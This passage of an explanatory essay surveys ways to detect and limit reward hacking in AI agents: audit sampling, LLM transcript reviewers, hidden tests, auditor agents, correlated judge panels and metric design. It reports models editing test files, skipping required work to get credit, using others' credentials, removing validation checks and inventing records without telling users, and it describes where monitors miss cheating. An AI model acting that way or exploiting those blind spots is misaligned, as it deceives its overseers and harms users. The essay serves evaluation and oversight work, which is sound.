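Checking 300 refunds at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours, so the shop may want to concentrate on suspicious ones. Suppose a monitor flags 500 of the month's 10,000 refunds. The auditor checks 100 flagged refunds and finds 40 bad ones, then checks 200 unflagged refunds and finds 2. At those rates, about 200 of the 500 flagged refunds and 95 of the 9,500 unflagged ones are bad, or about 3% overall. Pooling the two samples would give 42 in 300, or 14%, which is far too high because she deliberately checked a larger share of the flagged refunds.

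By the same figures, the monitor catches an estimated 200 of 295 bad refunds, or 68%. But when a sample turns up 2 in 200, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.6%, so the monitor might catch as few as 37% or as many as 88%. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 confirmed violations for a usable estimate of this kind. If one transcript in ten contains a violation, a person would have to screen about 1,000 transcripts to find that many.

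An audit describes the version of the agent that produced the sampled cases. If the shop spends another month tuning the agent to pass more often, the tuning will favour anything that passes, including kinds of false pass too rare to appear in the sample, so the 4% will be poor evidence about the new version. Repeating the audit helps, but comparing two audits of 300 refunds each would detect a rise from 4% to 8% only about half the time. To notice a slow decline, the shop would need larger samples or several months of results.

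### Transcript review by language models

People can't read everything that agents write. CAISI therefore has language models read the transcripts first. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the prompt that each reviewer model receives, which contains:

- a rubric listing known kinds of cheating on that benchmark, plus an "other" category
- examples of what to flag and what to leave alone
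- the transcript, including tool calls and their results
- the original score and information about the intended solution

Three models review each transcript. For every suspected problem, each gives a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI counts a detection if the average confidence is at least 5, and people then confirm the cases of successful cheating. Averaging reduces the effect of one model's mistake, but it can hide a problem that only one model recognises. If one model gives 9 and the other two give 2, the average is 4.3, so the problem isn't counted.

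CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, for example by flagging every internet search. People can discard false alarms, but they are unlikely to find cheating that the reviewers missed. Describing the intended solution to the reviewers made them much more reliable on hacking puzzles, which hide their answers in many different ways. CAISI doesn't estimate what share of the cheating its procedure finds.

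Mohl and colleagues did measure this, for four kinds of flaw in benchmarks. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed transcripts from five benchmarks, and people graded a sample of both flagged and unflagged transcripts:

| Flaw | Caught by GPT-5.4 | Caught by Sonnet 4.6 | Caught by either | Sound transcripts flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer available without doing the task | 70% | 42% | 75% | 20% |
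| Unclear answer format | 25% | 45% | 61% | 13% |
| Answer easy to guess | 93% | 44% | 93% | 17% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 17% | 78% | 17% |

Accepting a flag from either model catches more flaws but gives people more false alarms to check. For broken tools, only about one flag in seven was correct. The estimates are also imprecise; the 78%, for example, has an interval from 45% to 100%.

Some of the flags were clearly useful. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. One of its tasks is to run three programs and read two labels from the resulting graph. GPT-5.4 found the labels in the plotting code and never ran the programs, but it still received credit for reproducing the result.

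The human graders could see the models' findings when they graded these transcripts, which may have made the models look more accurate. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend hiding such findings from graders where possible. They also recommend reviewing a sample of unflagged cases and repeating the validation whenever the reviewer model changes.

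Even a good reviewer may lack the evidence it needs. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task, transcript and outcome for each of 40 runs, but no records from outside the agent's environment. The model missed 65% of the reward hacking and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, which is worse than chance. To settle such cases, people also used the grader's code and records of whether an exploit had affected the score.

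LLM judges did much better in a study by Gabor and colleagues, where they examined submitted programs. GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on the unambiguous problems. However, the comparison included only 12 examples of reward hacking, and an answer written directly into a program is easy to see. People also didn't check every solution that the automatic methods had passed, so they could have missed some hacks.

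Comparing several attempts may make reward hacks easier to detect. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents 517 synthetic transcripts, just over half of which contain a hack. GPT-5.2 scored 45% when it judged one transcript at a time and 63% when it judged them in groups. These are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 for hacked and honest transcripts, rather than the share of hacks caught. A coin toss would score about 50%. The gain from comparison is substantial, but 63% is still a weak basis for deciding automatically which runs to trust.

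### Hidden tests and held-out graders

A *held-out* test or grader is one that the developer doesn't use to optimise the system. If an agent passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones, it may have fitted its work to the visible tests. Hidden tests take little effort to run once somebody has written them, and they can check every submission.

Gabor and colleagues hid 30% of the tests for each programming problem, up to ten tests. On unambiguous problems, nine solutions by three commercial coding agents passed all the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Four were honest attempts, three used a shortcut that worked only for some inputs, and two were reward hacks. A failed hidden test was therefore a good reason to read the code, but not enough to show that the agent had cheated.

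Hidden tests also missed some bad solutions. Three programs written by Claude Code used a shortcut that passed both the visible and hidden tests because neither set covered the cases where the shortcut failed. Some other programs contained answers copied from the tests but still failed the visible tests. A researcher who examined only passing solutions would have missed these.

A model can also score lower on hidden tests than on visible ones because of cheating, lack of skill, or both. *SpecBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on long projects, found that strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. *SpecBench* treats the gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking. But weaker models may just write code with more bugs, and *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that this pattern alone isn't evidence of hacking.

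Held-out tests lose their value if developers use them to choose between versions. Suppose the shop has 40 equally good versions of its refund function, each of which gives the right answer in 80% of all possible cases. It runs them on 300 held-out tests and keeps the best. If the results are independent, the winner will score about 85% on average, with the extra five points due to luck. The shop could avoid this by choosing the winner with one set of tests and scoring it once on another.

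A second LLM judge is a less reliable held-out grader than a new set of tests, because answers that fool one judge can also fool others, as they did in the monitor experiments by Wong and colleagues.

### Auditor agents that search for failures

Random audits usually miss rare failures, and a fixed test covers only situations that someone has thought of. OpenAI therefore gives *auditor agents* a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour. An auditor agent changes a task or its environment, observes how the model responds, and uses the result to plan the next attempt.

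For example, an auditor agent could give the refund agent a customer whose order is missing. If the refund agent reports the missing order, the auditor might add an urgent deadline or leave another employee's password in a file. OpenAI reports that its audits have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI checks such findings and turns some into fixed tests to compare models and try out remedies.

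Because the auditor agent looks for the worst cases, its success rate doesn't estimate how often users will encounter them. That rate also depends heavily on how people set up the audit. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues tested this in *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) with Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario, a second acts in it and a third scores the result. They ran about 20 audits per condition for each of four pairs of auditor and target models, and scored reward hacking from 1 to 10.

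Giving the auditor a real codebase as inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairs scored near the minimum with or without it. Giving the auditor transcripts of the target model on a related benchmark raised the score in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of this increase also appeared when the auditor received only the benchmark's abstract. The abstract may have given the auditor better ideas for provoking the behaviour, in which case the auditor learned little from the transcripts themselves.

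In the two pairs where the codebase reduced reward hacking, the judges also rated the scenarios as more realistic. The models may have hacked less because the situation seemed real, or because the codebase limited the auditor's choice of scenarios. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Slater and colleagues also found that the codebase had no consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests.

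An auditor agent can show that a failure is possible by finding an example, which a developer can then investigate. The average score it gives is much less informative. If a developer changes both the model and the auditor's instructions, a fall in the average from 5 to 2 could come entirely from the new instructions.

### Combining checks with different errors

Three checks that each miss 10% of bad refunds would together miss only 1 in 1,000 if their errors were independent. But if all three rely on the customer's message, and 5% of bad refunds come with a story that gets past all of them, the combination misses at least 5%. Optimisation makes this worse because an exploit is rewarded only if all three checks miss it.

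Researchers describe the effect of shared errors on a panel of judges as an *effective number of votes*. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine LLM judges, which gives 2.18 effective votes. All nine gave the wrong answer on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. At this correlation, adding more judges cannot raise the number of effective votes above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

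Judges on other panels also share errors, so each panel is worth fewer independent votes than it has judges. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) amounted to about 3.5 independent ones, and using different model families or prompt styles did not remove the shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations gave about 2.6 effective votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a judge from a new family added more than a new prompt for an existing one.

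A panel can still be worth using, as in *SynthAVE*, where the panel did better than any of its members. But the best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* (2026) was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, and used three times as much compute. Adding a different kind of evidence should usually help more than adding another model. The refund shop could combine the courier's record, an LLM judge's reading of the complaint and occasional phone calls to customers, since a story that fools the judge doesn't change the courier's record.

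### Closing loopholes without blocking useful work

Closing a loophole in an evaluation can also prevent legitimate work. CAISI found that agents used the internet mostly to install software, and sometimes to consult documentation. It now runs coding evaluations fully offline, but allows package installation and a list of approved sites in cyber evaluations. Blocking all internet access would prevent agents from looking up answers, but the evaluation might then underestimate what they could do in ordinary use.

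CAISI also rewrote its instructions. On CVE-Bench, it had told models not to look up additional vulnerability details online. The new rules allow models to download and inspect the target's source code, as a human researcher would, but forbid them to look up analyses of the vulnerability. They also state that an attack counts only if it uses the intended flaw.

Clearer instructions don't work equally well for every model. *BAITBENCH* (2026) put optional shortcuts into machine-learning tasks and tested seven models with and without a rule about valid solutions. The rule reduced GPT-5.4's rate of reward hacking from 62.2% to 37.8%. The other six models' rates changed by less than 9 percentage points, which could be chance, and two of those rates rose slightly.

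A model can also have a low hacking rate because it does less work. One Kimi model hacked in 20.8% of all *BAITBENCH* runs, but in 46.8% of the runs the benchmark classified as engaged. A developer who reports that a remedy reduced hacking should therefore also report how much useful work the model still completes, as Wong and colleagues did in their monitor experiments.

### Stopping before the proxy fails

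A developer can also use *early stopping*, which means ending the optimisation before true quality falls too far, or ideally before it falls at all. In the earlier invented example of best-of-n sampling, choosing among 6 answers gives about three quarters of the maximum gain in true quality, as much as choosing among 22,000. Stopping early therefore protects a developer who doesn't know where true quality peaks from over-optimising, while giving up fairly little of the gain.

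Finding the version where quality peaked can take a lot of work. Auditing 300 answers from each of ten saved versions would mean investigating 3,000 answers. Many developers would audit only two or three versions and could miss the point where quality began to fall.

Another option is to penalize KL divergence from the starting model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this had about the same effect as stopping training earlier. The penalty restricts helpful changes along with harmful ones, can fail if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, and doesn't correct faults the starting model already had.

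Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, recommends setting a standard instead of rewarding the highest possible score. The refund shop could accept any version of its agent that passes 95% of its checks, then choose among those versions by their audit results. This removes the incentive to raise a score from 95% to 99% by dubious means. But a limit can become a target too. Manheim describes airlines that respond to a cap on crews' working hours by scheduling them as close to the cap as possible.

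### Making a check harder to aim at

Manheim also discusses four ways to make a metric harder to exploit. His examples come mostly from schools, companies and public policy, so they don't show how much each method would help with AI systems.

*Secrecy* means that the people or systems under evaluation don't know the metric. It tends to become less effective over time, because they can infer the metric from what earns a reward. This limits its use in AI training, since a model can learn which outputs a judge scores highly from the rewards alone. Secrecy works better for an audit whose results are never used in training.

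*Randomisation* makes it uncertain which check will apply, and is most useful when checking every case would cost too much. Suppose the shop phones the courier about a random 10% of refunds. A customer with a false claim for $60 still succeeds nine times in ten, so the shop would need a penalty of more than $540 to make the claim unprofitable on average. A developer can impose an equally harsh penalty in training, but the strongest penalties in Wong and colleagues' experiments sometimes produced a model that gave only incorrect answers.

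*Diversification* adds measures of neglected qualities. Manheim argues that even a rough measure can help if the quality previously had no weight. In the effort model, such a measure would move some of the refund agent's work back to checking whether the shop owes the money. More measures don't help if the same trick satisfies all of them, and each one costs money to collect and protect.

With *criteria set afterwards*, the evaluator decides part of the metric only once the work is complete. For instance, the shop could announce five possible checks and choose their weights after the agent has handled the month's requests. Nobody can aim at weights that haven't been chosen, but the delay makes feedback less useful, and the evaluator could choose weights that produce the result they want. Manheim suggests leaving only part of the metric open and letting somebody who isn't directly involved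 decide it. In AI development, the protection lasts for one round, because the developer can train the next model on the criteria the evaluator chose for the last one.

### The dispute over deeper remedies

Some researchers mainly want better checks. The best argument for them is that a sound check works whatever the model's goal. For instance, restoring the original test files on SWE-bench Verified undid the models' edits to them, and nobody had to understand why the models made those edits or train them to stop.

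Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco reply in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) that replacing each failed test only gains time, because the same pressure then acts on the new one. They note that several standard benchmarks got into GPT-4's training data. This is a good argument about public benchmarks, but their claim that every metric decays under enough pressure is too strong. Restoring the test files, for example, works just as well however often models try to edit them.

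AISI considers training models not to cheat a more fundamental solution. This would help most where success is hard to verify, as in AI safety research, because better checks may not be available there. But AISI notes that researchers reported cheating in leading models more than a year earlier, and warns that removing it "may not be easy". Developers would still need checks to find out whether the training had worked.

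In an article for Social Europe, the economist Daron Acemoglu argues for simpler metrics and AI systems with narrow tasks, such as legal work. He suspects that developers distort a model's general behaviour by repeatedly retraining the whole model to score well on particular tasks. If a system does only legal work, a flaw from its training can't affect medical advice or software. Its developers can also design their metrics for that work alone.

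Acemoglu acknowledges that nobody can be sure whether this distortion occurs. Simpler metrics may also be easier to exploit. The refund agent has a narrow task and three simple conditions, which it can satisfy without checking whether the parcel arrived. The courier's delivery scan is also simple, but the agent can't write it. Acemoglu's proposal is therefore most convincing for tasks whose outcome somebody can observe independently. Narrow systems would also lose some of the usefulness that makes general models attractive.

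Gasser and colleagues propose that institutions check the measurements themselves through periodic independent reviews, several evaluators with different incentives, and *sunset clauses*, under which a benchmark becomes invalid unless somebody shows that it still works. They compare the problem with the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a misshapen mirror. Tests before the launch had wrongly indicated that the mirror's shape was correct because the testing instruments were miscalibrated, and nobody had made an effective independent check. Developers have a similar reason to trust a flattering score, and they also profit from it. The Next Web presents AISI's findings on cheating as support for independent testing before release.

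An outside evaluator may still make the same mistakes as the developer if both use the same LLM judges. It also needs access to the model and enough time. AISI warns that faster releases could put pressure on outside evaluators and make thorough verification difficult. Gasser and colleagues say that existing institutions aren't yet capable of the work they propose. A sunset clause would force a decision when an audit is out of date, but a regulator might renew the benchmark without testing it if no qualified evaluator is available.
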